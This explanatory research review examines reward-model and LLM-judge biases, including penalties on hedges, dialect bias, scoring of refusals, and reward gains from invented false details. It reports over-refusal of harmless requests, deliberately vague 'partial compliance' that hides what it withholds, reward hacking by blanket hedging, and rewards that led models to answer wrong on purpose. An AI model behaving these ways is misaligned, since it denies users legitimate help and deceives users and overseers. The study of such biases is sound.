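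Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best accuracy on pairs, at 70%, and it found the best of the four answers 49% of the time. Reward models therefore adjust to what the user asks for, but not reliably. These scores combine all five scales, so they can't show whether the mistakes lean toward formal or technical answers. Some mistakes probably don't come from a preference for any style, because when Zhou and Li reworded a request without changing its meaning, the same model's ranking of the four answers changed in about 42% of cases.

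### Mainstream English and other dialects

Official statements in the United States nearly always use the mainstream dialect of English, so a bias toward that dialect would help institutional prose. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. This is indirect evidence about formality, because people can speak formally or casually in either dialect.

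The researchers first converted 1,843 test items from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, into African American Language using grammar and spelling rules. The reward models' accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one item, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model preferred the refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but the reply that gave a PIN when it was in African American Language.

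A reward model might be less accurate on one dialect just because it understands that dialect less well, so the second experiment tested for a preference by comparing the scores of two versions of the same text. On the converted RewardBench responses, all 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language, and two had no significant preference. SOLAR, which did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the plainer one, had the strongest preference for African American Language.

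The conflict suggests that the reward models may have been penalizing awkward text as well as the dialect. In an earlier validation of some of the conversion rules, linguistics students who speak African American Language rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. The pairs written by people are also limited as evidence because most began as tweets, not answers to a question. The researchers therefore had to score them with an empty prompt, which is rare in reward model training.

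Mire and colleagues also found that the models favored replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. That experiment used converted text as well, so the same doubt applies.

### The style of particular language models

The last piece of evidence concerns a style without naming its features. Fein and colleagues asked whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. For a response y to a prompt x, they calculated how probable the response is according to language model m, and adjusted for its size:

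s_m = log P_m(y|x) / (number of bytes in y)

A high value might only mean that the response is ordinary text that any language model would find probable. They therefore subtracted the median value for the other language models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s for the other models

Suppose a response gets −0.5 from a Llama model and the median for the others is −0.6. The difference of +0.1 means the response is more typical of that Llama model than of the rest. The researchers calculated this difference for ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to realistic prompts. They then correlated it with the scores from five reward models.

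The correlations had an average absolute value of 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how it ranked responses. For individual language models, they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The reward models thus scored text typical of some language models higher and text typical of others lower. The newest reward models were about as sensitive as the oldest.

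Part of this correlation may reflect quality. If one language model is better at recognizing good answers, it will assign them higher probability than the other models do, so even a reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would produce a positive correlation. The measure also doesn't identify the favored styles, which could be formal, chatty, or distinctive in a way no reader would notice.

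## Do reward models reward or penalize admissions of uncertainty?

Reward models mostly penalize admissions of uncertainty. In controlled tests, adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to an answer usually lowers its score, even when the answer is wrong. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that reward models favor cautious institutional prose as a whole.

### An early test with unfinished answers

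In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. Most of the prompts told the model to say how certain it was. On average, 20% of the responses contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Only 53% of the responses with strengtheners were correct. Before RLHF, some of these models used more hedges than strengtheners, so the researchers looked for the cause in reward models and preference data.

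They tested the same DeBERTa reward model that favored padded math solutions, which comes from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Each prompt asked for the capital of a country, and each response was only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", without naming a city. They took 30 common openings from the language models' responses. The last column below shows how often people in a separate experiment relied on an AI answer that began with each opening.

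| Opening | Average reward score | People who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored hedges lowest by a wide margin. It also scored strengtheners about 3 points below plain statements, so it did not simply favor confidence.

The test was artificial. Raters rarely see answers that stop before the name of the city, so the reward model's training data probably didn't include any. The scores show how the model responds to the words themselves, but not how much a hedge would lower the score of a complete answer, or whether that penalty would outweigh the credit for being correct.

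The choices in the training data were much less lopsided. Across four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If that means roughly 45% against 55%, a score gap of 0.2 would reproduce the raters' choices, but DeBERTa's gap was 5.9. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated a mild preference, although the unfinished answers may account for some of the difference.

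These counts are correlations, so they don't prove raters disliked the hedges themselves. Hedged answers may have been wrong more often, and some hedges probably came from the deflecting responses that HH-RLHF raters marked down.

### What readers do with a hedge

The reliance figures come from a game that Zhou and colleagues designed to test how people interpret these phrases. Participants saw a difficult question about a capital city and the opening of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. The 25 participants treated a plain statement almost exactly like a confident one. Removing a hedge from a doubtful answer therefore leads most readers to rely on the answer.

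Participants' reliance on an answer varied widely with the hedge. Only 4% relied on answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's". An average score across hedges can hide these differences.

A longer version of the game showed complete answers and told participants after each of 50 rounds whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Three groups of 25 people played with different versions of Marvin:

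| Marvin's wording | Good decisions while the wording was misleading | Good decisions in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched correctness | – | 97% |
| Confident on five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five correct answers early on | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more damage at first than misplaced confidence, but people recovered once the wording became accurate. They did not fully recover from misplaced confidence, and some even began to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small and the questions were trivia, but the result suggests a reward model does lasting harm if it trains a chatbot to drop hedges from wrong answers.

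### Confidence scores added at random

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used numerical confidence ratings instead of hedges. They had noticed that models trained with RLHF tended to report confidence near the top of a 0–10 scale, and suspected that reward models were responsible. To test this, they added a final line such as "Confidence: 2" to responses from RewardBench, choosing the number at random from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. The prompt included an instruction to give a rating and an explanation of the scale.

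When two copies of a response differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether RewardBench marks the response as better or worse. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without any scores. Every reward model tested showed the bias to some degree, and it weakened but did not disappear when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction to state a confidence score from the prompt.

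This preference is partly defensible. One test response is a sound guide to detailing a car, followed by "Confidence: 2". The instruction defined the number as the model's certainty that its answer was accurate or helpful, so a reward model could reasonably treat a low number as a warning that something may be wrong. A bonus for high confidence on a bad response is harder to justify, though the worse response in a RewardBench pair is not always factually wrong.

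Fein and colleagues tried the same idea with the words "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded which label raised the score most, then measured how well that label correlated with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. The correlations ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even in the better reward models, the preferred label was only loosely related to correctness.

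### One question, four answers

The most direct test is the one by Fein and colleagues that compares correct and incorrect answers with and without a hedge. An invented example shows which preferences count as mistakes. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and a reward model gives these scores:

| Version | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C | The answer is Canberra. | 3.0 |
| I | The answer is Sydney. | 1.5 |
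| C+U | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. | 0.8 |
| I+U | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. | −0.7 |

The model adds 1.5 points for the right city and subtracts 2.2 for the hedge. It ranks four of the six possible pairs correctly, placing the plain "Canberra" above the other three answers and the hedged "Canberra" above the hedged "Sydney". It wrongly places the plain "Sydney" above the hedged "Canberra", which is correct, and above the hedged "Sydney", which at least includes a warning.

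A plain "Sydney" scores higher than a hedged "Canberra" only if the penalty for hedging is larger than the credit for being correct. A reward model that is better at recognizing correct answers will therefore choose the wrong city less often, even if it penalizes hedges just as heavily.

The actual results, averaged over the four sets of questions, were:

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
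|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

On average, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the correct answer about 73% of the time when both answers were plain, but 46% of the time when the correct one was hedged, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

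Newer training data seems to have reversed the old length bias, but the penalty on hedges has not reversed. The four newer models penalize hedges more consistently than DeBERTa does. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, partly because it was already close to guessing on these questions. But it also preferred the hedged wrong answer about a third of the time, far more often than any of the Skywork models did.

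The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on that set, but only 6% of the time on math questions. How a reward model scores a hedge can therefore depend heavily on the subject.

Apart from that exception, the penalty had little to do with whether the reward model could answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the answer to the hedged one 98% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first, and 94% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer first, even though hedging was more warranted in the second case. The model seems to penalize certain words almost automatically. This is consistent with Fein and colleagues' finding that they could remove most of the penalty by deleting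 a single direction from the model's internal representation of the text.

### LLM judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether LLM judges have the same problem. For its benchmark, EMBER, GPT-4o inserted common hedges and strengtheners into existing responses, and people checked the results. In one task, the judge was given a question and a reference answer and decided whether a response was correct. In the other, it had to pick the correct response out of two.

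| Judge | Accepts a correct answer, plain | Accepts a correct answer, hedged | Accuracy lost in pairs when only the correct response is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 5.0 |

The two middle columns are for answers written by GPT-4. The last column compares a hedged correct answer with an unhedged wrong one, as in the Canberra example. The smaller judges lost about as much accuracy as the newer reward models, but GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lost much less.

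GPT-4o's robustness depended on the task. It was the most robust judge when comparing pairs of answers, but when given a reference answer, it rejected many hedged answers that matched it. The wording of some hedges may have contributed. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds like the start of a refusal even though an answer follows. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted hedged correct answers slightly more often than plain ones.

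Most of the judges also accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained strengtheners, but the effect was smaller. They favored plain statements most, then strengtheners, then hedges, the same order as DeBERTa's scores.

People did not make these mistakes. Nine annotators judged 100 of the answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had the reference answers, so they were checking for a match rather than choosing the answer they liked. The result shows that people can ignore a hedge when they know the correct answer, but not that raters do so when they don't know it.

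The penalty can be large enough to reverse a ranking of chatbots. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Some drop was reasonable because the hedges went into good and bad responses alike, and a needless hedge makes a good response slightly worse. But the weaker model's unchanged responses now won more than three quarters of the time.

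*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that LLM judges also preferred confident answers to hedged ones in simulated job interviews. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, and every model tested scored hedged answers lower.

### What happens to "I don't know"

Unlike a hedged answer, "I don't know" gives no answer at all. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined what raised and lowered the scores of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on part of HH-RLHF. The study used sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal activity into 32,000 features per layer, then removed individual features and measured how the score changed.

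One of the features responded to "I don't know" and lowered the score. In one pair, human raters had chosen the response that contained the phrase. Removing the feature raised that response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the model's reaction to the phrase changed, not the text. In another test, "I don't know" scored lower than "Paris is the capital of France" as a reply to an unrelated question, although the honest admission was the better reply, if not a very helpful one.

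The training data may explain part of this. A reader of the study found 165 pairs in HH-RLHF where only the preferred response contained the phrase and 230 where only the other response did. A reward model that could detect only this phrase would best fit those pairs by penalizing it by log(230/165), or about 0.33 points. The penalty of 1.2 points in the example is larger, but it is not typical because the study selected examples where removing the feature had the greatest effect.

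This is also a weak and fairly old reward model, and the study examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. The model penalized web addresses at least as strongly, so some of its scoring patterns may be peculiar to it.

### Could a reward model learn to favor hedges?

Reward models don't inherently penalize doubt. If raters chose hedged answers more often, the same training procedure would reward hedging. OpenAI's researchers suspected that something like this made InstructGPT overhedge.

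*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model that may have learned to favor hedging. The model was trained on a control dataset, for comparison with models trained on two datasets that favored harmful responses. In the control dataset, the chosen responses averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43. The model still preferred harmful responses in 9.5% of test pairs, and the paper suggests this may be because the harmful responses in the test contained more hedges.

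Length is an equally plausible explanation. The chosen responses in the control dataset were also longer, at 139 tokens against 107, and chosen and rejected responses both contained about four hedge words per 100 tokens. The reward model may have learned to favor longer responses, which contain more hedge words because they contain more words overall. To settle the question, researchers would have to train reward models on pairs that match in length and differ only in hedging.

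### When is a penalty on hedges a mistake?

Hedging on a well-known fact makes an answer less useful. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia gains nothing from "I'm not entirely sure" and may waste time checking, so part of the penalty in these experiments is justified.

Developers sometimes penalize hedges to stop a model from using them to avoid penalties for errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images, with a judge that checks individual claims. The model could try to game the judge by qualifying everything, so each caption is allowed a limited number of uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer captions are allowed more. Each phrase beyond the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.9, so five extra phrases cut it by roughly 40%.

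When a model should say "I don't know" depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being correct should answer when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which means when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With λ at 100, the paper's suggestion for medical diagnosis, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A fixed penalty on "I don't know" can't suit both cases. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some rewards for doubt led models to get questions wrong on purpose, mostly by abstaining.

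Hedges are useful when they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, but boilerplate hedges appear regardless of accuracy. The scoring system from the Marvin game can show how much this difference matters. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and a reader relies on every plain answer and looks up every hedged one.

| Use of hedges | Plain and correct | Plain and wrong | Reader's score |
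|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| 40 hedges that track doubt (25 on wrong answers) | 55 | 5 | +50 |
| 40 boilerplate hedges (12 on wrong answers) | 42 | 18 | +24 |

The same number of hedges can help or hurt readers, depending on whether the hedges mark real uncertainty or are boilerplate. A reward model that made chatbots drop boilerplate hedges would help readers.

All the controlled tests of hedged answers used boilerplate that did not depend on how uncertain the answer was. Fein and colleagues put the same sentence in front of every answer, and EMBER added hedges to both correct and incorrect responses. Leng and colleagues added random confidence numbers, and Zhou and colleagues scored openings with no answers attached.

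The results are still relevant to honest hedges, because a reward model scores one response at a time. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney" gets the same score whether the chatbot hedges selectively or all the time. In the table, 25 of the 40 hedges that track doubt are on wrong answers, where penalizing the hedge is a mistake, compared with 12 of the 40 boilerplate hedges. A reward model with a fixed penalty for hedging therefore makes more mistakes about a well-calibrated chatbot than about one that hedges at random.

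Careful writers also give specific reasons for doubt, as in "The trial had only 40 patients, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks." None of these experiments included hedges of that kind. Reward models might score them much higher than "I'm not entirely sure", because they also give the reader the source of the doubt and something to check.

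## Do reward models favor refusals, disclaimers and official-sounding answers?

Reward models tend to score refusals highly when the user has stated a harmful purpose, but they don't favor refusals in general. They differ in how they score refusals of requests that only look harmful. There is clearer evidence that they give higher scores to answers with official-sounding additions, such as a claim of objectivity or a quotation from a named authority, but most of that evidence comes from a single reward model.

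### How people react to five kinds of response

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared people's reactions to refusals with the scores that reward models give them. They chose 20 questions that sound harmless, such as how to start a fire without matches, and had GPT-4o write five responses to each:

- **Direct refusal** declines without giving a reason.
- **Explained refusal** declines and says why.
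- **Redirection** declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance** sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague. It discusses the topic in general terms, leaves out anything the user could act on, and never mentions that it is holding back.
- **Full compliance** answers the question.

The 480 participants each rated eight responses, for 3,840 ratings in all. Before each response, they read a motive and were asked to imagine it was their own. For the fire question, the benign motive was a camping trip and the malicious one was destroying evidence of a crime. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression.

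| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

People liked the full answer best, but they minded the vague answer much less than any open refusal. The imagined motive made little difference. Satisfaction with partial compliance, for example, was almost identical under both motives.

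Participants rated the vague answer about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons, even though the vague answer hid the fact that anything was missing. Each participant saw only one response to a question, so they had no specific answer to compare it with. They might have rated the vague answer as less transparent if they had seen what the chatbot left out.

The participants were also playing a role, and none of the questions was openly dangerous. Their ratings show how people react to refusals that seem unnecessary. People may react differently when a model refuses to help with a serious crime.

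### How reward models rank the same responses

Zheng and colleagues then scored all five kinds of response with five reward models and with GPT-4o as an LLM judge. They used a larger set of 45 harmless-sounding questions and 440 questions from CASE-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but can be innocent in context. Each evaluator scored the responses with no motive stated, with a benign motive and with a malicious one.

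When the harmless-sounding questions included a stated malicious motive, most of the evaluators switched from favoring full and partial compliance to favoring direct and explained refusals. This is reasonable, since an answer that suits a camper may be wrong to give an arsonist. It also means that one sentence of context can reverse the results of a refusal test.

The six reward models disagreed on the CASE-Bench questions, which an average over them would hide. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the other four ranked it lower. Training a chatbot with either of those two would reward compliance on requests where another reward model might reward a refusal.

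The evaluators often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four alternatives to a full answer, although people had rated it highest of the four. When the motive was malicious, several evaluators ranked direct refusal, people's least favorite, first. The paper says partial compliance ranked low under all conditions, but this seems inconsistent with its finding that the evaluators favored full and partial compliance when the motive was benign. The low ranking is therefore best supported for malicious motives.

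### Why would reward models penalize vagueness here?

This result complicates the claim that reward models favor vague answers. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models tended to favor the vague answer, while people tended to favor the specific one. Here, people tolerated the vague answer, but the reward models gave it lower scores. Both experiments included the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

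The alternatives were different, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a vague answer with a specific one, while the ranking by Zheng and colleagues also included refusals. A single reward model could produce both results. Suppose it gives 2 points to a specific answer, 2.3 to a vague one and 0 to a refusal, and subtracts 4 points from any response that seems to cooperate with a harmful purpose:

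| Response | No harmful purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Vague answer | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

This model always ranks the vague answer above the specific one, but it ranks a refusal above both when the purpose is harmful. Nobody has tested whether real reward models work this way.

Some written standards for judges would have the same effect. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives its LLM judges a rubric for unsafe prompts that calls for an immediate, unambiguous refusal with a brief reason. It penalizes "any compliance" and hedging that could enable harm. A response that sounds cooperative but says little would lose to a flat refusal under these rules. For safe prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, the paper uses a different rubric that penalizes unnecessary refusals and deflection.

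The reward models' ranking can also be defended, since user satisfaction doesn't settle which response is better. A chatbot that pretends to help while withholding the useful part misleads the user, but after a refusal the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

### LLM judges are more lenient toward ethical refusals

Voters on LMArena strongly dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested whether LLM judges share this dislike. The study had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose between the responses in 49,938 pairs that people had voted on at the site.

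A classifier sorted the responses by whether they refused the request or only added a disclaimer, and by whether the reason was ethical or technical. A disclaimer states a concern or limitation but still answers at least part of the question. For example, "I can't help with that because it may be harmful" is an ethical refusal, and "I can't answer because I lack real-time data" is a technical one.

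People called far more ties than the judges did, so the raw win rates are misleading. The table excludes ties and shows how often each kind of response won the remaining comparisons, calculated from the study's figures.

| Response | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
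| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won more than twice as often with the judges as with people, but they still lost most of their comparisons. The judges therefore penalized these refusals less than people did, but did not favor them. The gap between judges and people was much smaller for technical refusals, which suggests that the stated reason matters more than the act of refusing.

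Pasch found that answers with disclaimers, by contrast, won less often, after adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of the competing response. An ethical disclaimer was associated with a win rate about 6 points lower when people judged, 5 when GPT-4o did and 11 when Llama did. For technical disclaimers, the differences were 9, 6 and 12 points. These are correlations, so weaker answers may explain part of the difference.

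The gap for ethical refusals remained after the same adjustment: people penalized them by 32 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Llama by 23. Pasch does not say who was right. Many of the site's votes against refusals favored a chatbot that complied with a toxic request, so a judge that disagreed with them may have made the better decision. The study would have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones to show how much of the judges' leniency is a mistake.

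Refusals on ethical grounds, which judges treat leniently, are common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analyzed 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it tested usually gave ethical reasons for refusing.

### Does safety data teach the preference?

Pasch suggests that the judges are lenient toward refusals because their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, so they treat refusal as responsible behavior. The study didn't test this, and the judges' preferences could have other sources, since both are proprietary or heavily trained systems. The best causal evidence for reward models is still the relabeling experiment by Movva and colleagues, which showed that changing the labels can change how a reward model scores refusals.

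Developers also decide how to treat refusals when they build the data. *WildReward* (2026) derives training data for reward models from users' reactions in real chats. People who ask for something dangerous often react badly to a refusal, so a reward model trained on reactions alone would learn to penalize these refusals. The developers therefore use a language model to mark each refusal as correct if the request was harmful and as false if it was safe. If that language model wrongly judges safe requests to be harmful, the reward model could learn to favor unnecessary refusals.

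The wording of safety data can also make a model refuse too much. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Most of those responses began with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" before explaining the problem. They then removed the stock phrases, kept the explanations, and trained the models again from the same starting point.

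They tested the models on questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in one benchmark when the training data included the stock phrase, and 71% when it didn't. For Mistral-7B, leaving out the phrase raised the rate from 49% to 75%. Compliance with harmful requests also increased slightly, from between 0% and 2% to between 2% and 6%, depending on the model and test.

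Moving the stock phrase to the end of the response also helped, raising Llama's figure to 60%. Kim and Kim conclude that the phrase leads models to associate refusing with alarming words rather than with harmful intent. The study tested language models trained to write responses, not reward models, which score them. A reward model could learn the same shortcut if its safety data contained the same phrases, but the study doesn't show that any has.

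*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a related study, suggests that stating good intent can backfire for the same reason. It examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Language models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused even more often when users said they had authorization. The study again covers chatbots, not reward models, but its results are a reason to test stated permission separately from stated motive. Researchers including Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train models specifically to avoid such mistakes.

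### Official-sounding additions in one reward model

Automated search provides the most direct evidence about disclaimers and borrowed authority. Wang and colleagues tested 17 final candidates on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the table lists those closest to cautious institutional prose. Each range covers the results from the three rewriters, and the last column shows whether the effect was significant for both the reward model and the judge.

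| Added feature | Type of prompt | Change in reward | Judge prefers it | Passed both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim to offer objective analysis "without personal or political bias" | Opinions on politics | +1.2 to +1.3 | 36–41% | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% | Yes |
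| Checklist for reporting the behavior to the platform or police | Unethical requests | +0.6 to +2.1 | 12–33% | Yes |
| Technical clarifications in parentheses | The model's consciousness | +1.5 to +2.2 | 26–39% | Yes |
| Technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology | The model's consciousness | +0.2 to +2.2 | 21–29% | No |
| A sentence on what would change the model's view | Opinions on politics | +1.7 to +3.1 | 33–59% | No |

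By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 1.2 points means the reward model predicts that people will choose the version with the addition 77% of the time. A gain of 2.8 points, typical for the mental health advice, corresponds to 94%.

Some of these additions are plainly unhelpful. One user asked whether the trails behind aircraft are a cover story for population control. The original response was "I can't help with that", and the rewritten one added a suggestion to consider seeing a mental health professional. This did not answer the question, and a user could easily find it insulting. The claim of objectivity is a milder case, and the judge was close to indifferent to it, preferring it in about four pairs out of ten.

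The psychology vocabulary failed because the reward gain was large with only one of the three rewriters and too small to count as significant with the other two. If Wang and colleagues had used only the rewriter with the large gain, they might have reported a strong preference for jargon.

The sentence on what would change the model's view failed for a different reason. The reward model clearly favored it, but the judge did not clearly disfavor it. The sentence is a form of hedging because it admits that the stated opinion could be wrong, yet the same reward model heavily penalizes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". It may penalize only the stock phrase and not doubt that comes with substance, although political opinions and factual questions are too different for a firm comparison.

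### How far do these results extend?

Many of the original responses in this experiment were very short refusals written by small language models. Adding almost any relevant sentence to "I can't help with that" might have raised the reward, because it gives the reward model something new to score. Even adding "Hope this helps!" to the end of an answer about Python raised the reward by about 0.9 points, though it did not change the judge's assessment. A better control would add a neutral sentence of the same length to each response and compare the gains.

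Each preference applies only to the type of prompt in which the search found it. The search also covered medical advice, but none of the 17 candidates came from that topic. Advice to see a doctor may well raise the reward there too, but the judge may have approved of it because it is often appropriate in answers about health.

People did not rate these pairs, but raters in PRISM favored neutral, formal responses. Responses that claim to be objective might therefore appeal to some of the users whose choices reward models are meant to predict.

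He and colleagues found similar features in a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses scored by the model and kept the explanations that passed their counterfactual test. They identified six ways a response might raise its score without becoming better, including polished or prestigious language, redundant elaboration and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The sample is small, but the finding makes it less likely that the preference for official-sounding text is peculiar to Skywork. The reward for numerical uncertainty is another sign that reward models score a precise statement of doubt differently from "I'm not sure".

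### Invented details

The uncited quotations led Wang and colleagues to a more serious problem. In their test, users asked about events that sounded plausible but never happened, such as a newspaper's correction to a poll. The rewriter added a quotation from a made-up editor, and the reward went up. The researchers suspected that the reward model was responding to false detail in general. To test this, they told the rewriters to add specific, subtly false information about the event while keeping the length about the same and not changing whether the response declined to answer.

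The false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, about twice the gain from the quotations. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the version with false details about 93% of the time. The judge preferred that version in only 15.6% of pairs.

This result bears directly on accuracy, unlike the results for disclaimers, because the added material was false. An answer can also sound official by saying very little, but that doesn't add a falsehood the way citing a nonexistent authority does. The result also agrees with Zhou, Huang and colleagues' finding that false detail can help a bad answer win. A reward model that only reads the text can't look up whether a newspaper issued a correction, so it may have treated the details as evidence of knowledge.

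## Does training on these rewards make models polished and evasive?

Training against a reward model can make a chatbot's answers much longer and more heavily formatted, even when human raters only slightly preferred such answers. There is less evidence on evasiveness, and it is mixed. In the most relevant experiment, RLHF made a model's wording vaguer but also made statements like "I don't know" much rarer.

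### How selection amplifies a small preference

Suppose a reward model scores every answer as

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × style

so that a point of style counts half as much as a point of accuracy. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and best-of-n sampling picks the one with the highest reward. Assume that accuracy and style vary independently from answer to answer and that both follow a normal distribution.

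The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature of the winning answer therefore rises by 1.77 times its correlation with the reward. If σₐ is the spread (standard deviation) of accuracy among the 16 answers and σₛ the spread of style, then

rise in accuracy = 1.77 × σₐ / √(σₐ² + 0.25σₛ²)

rise in style = 1.77 × 0.5σₛ / √(σₐ² + 0.25σₛ²)

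with each rise measured in that feature's own standard deviations.

| Spread of accuracy | Spread of style | Rise in accuracy | Rise in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 1.77 |

The reward model gives style the same weight in every row. When accuracy varies as much as style, selection mostly improves accuracy, though the typical selected answer still has more style than about 79% of ordinary answers. That figure rises to 95% when the answers are nearly equal in accuracy.

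Candidates will often be nearly equal in accuracy. A good model gets an easy question right all 16 times, and it may get a question beyond its knowledge wrong all 16 times. Even when candidates do differ in accuracy, the difference has no effect on the reward if the reward model can't detect the errors.

Penalties reduce a trait in the same way that rewards increase it. If the reward model subtracts 0.5 for each point of expressed doubt, doubt falls by 0.79 standard deviations in the first row and 1.64 in the second. Training on a reward model that favors bold text and penalizes "I'm not sure" should therefore make answers more polished and less hedged.

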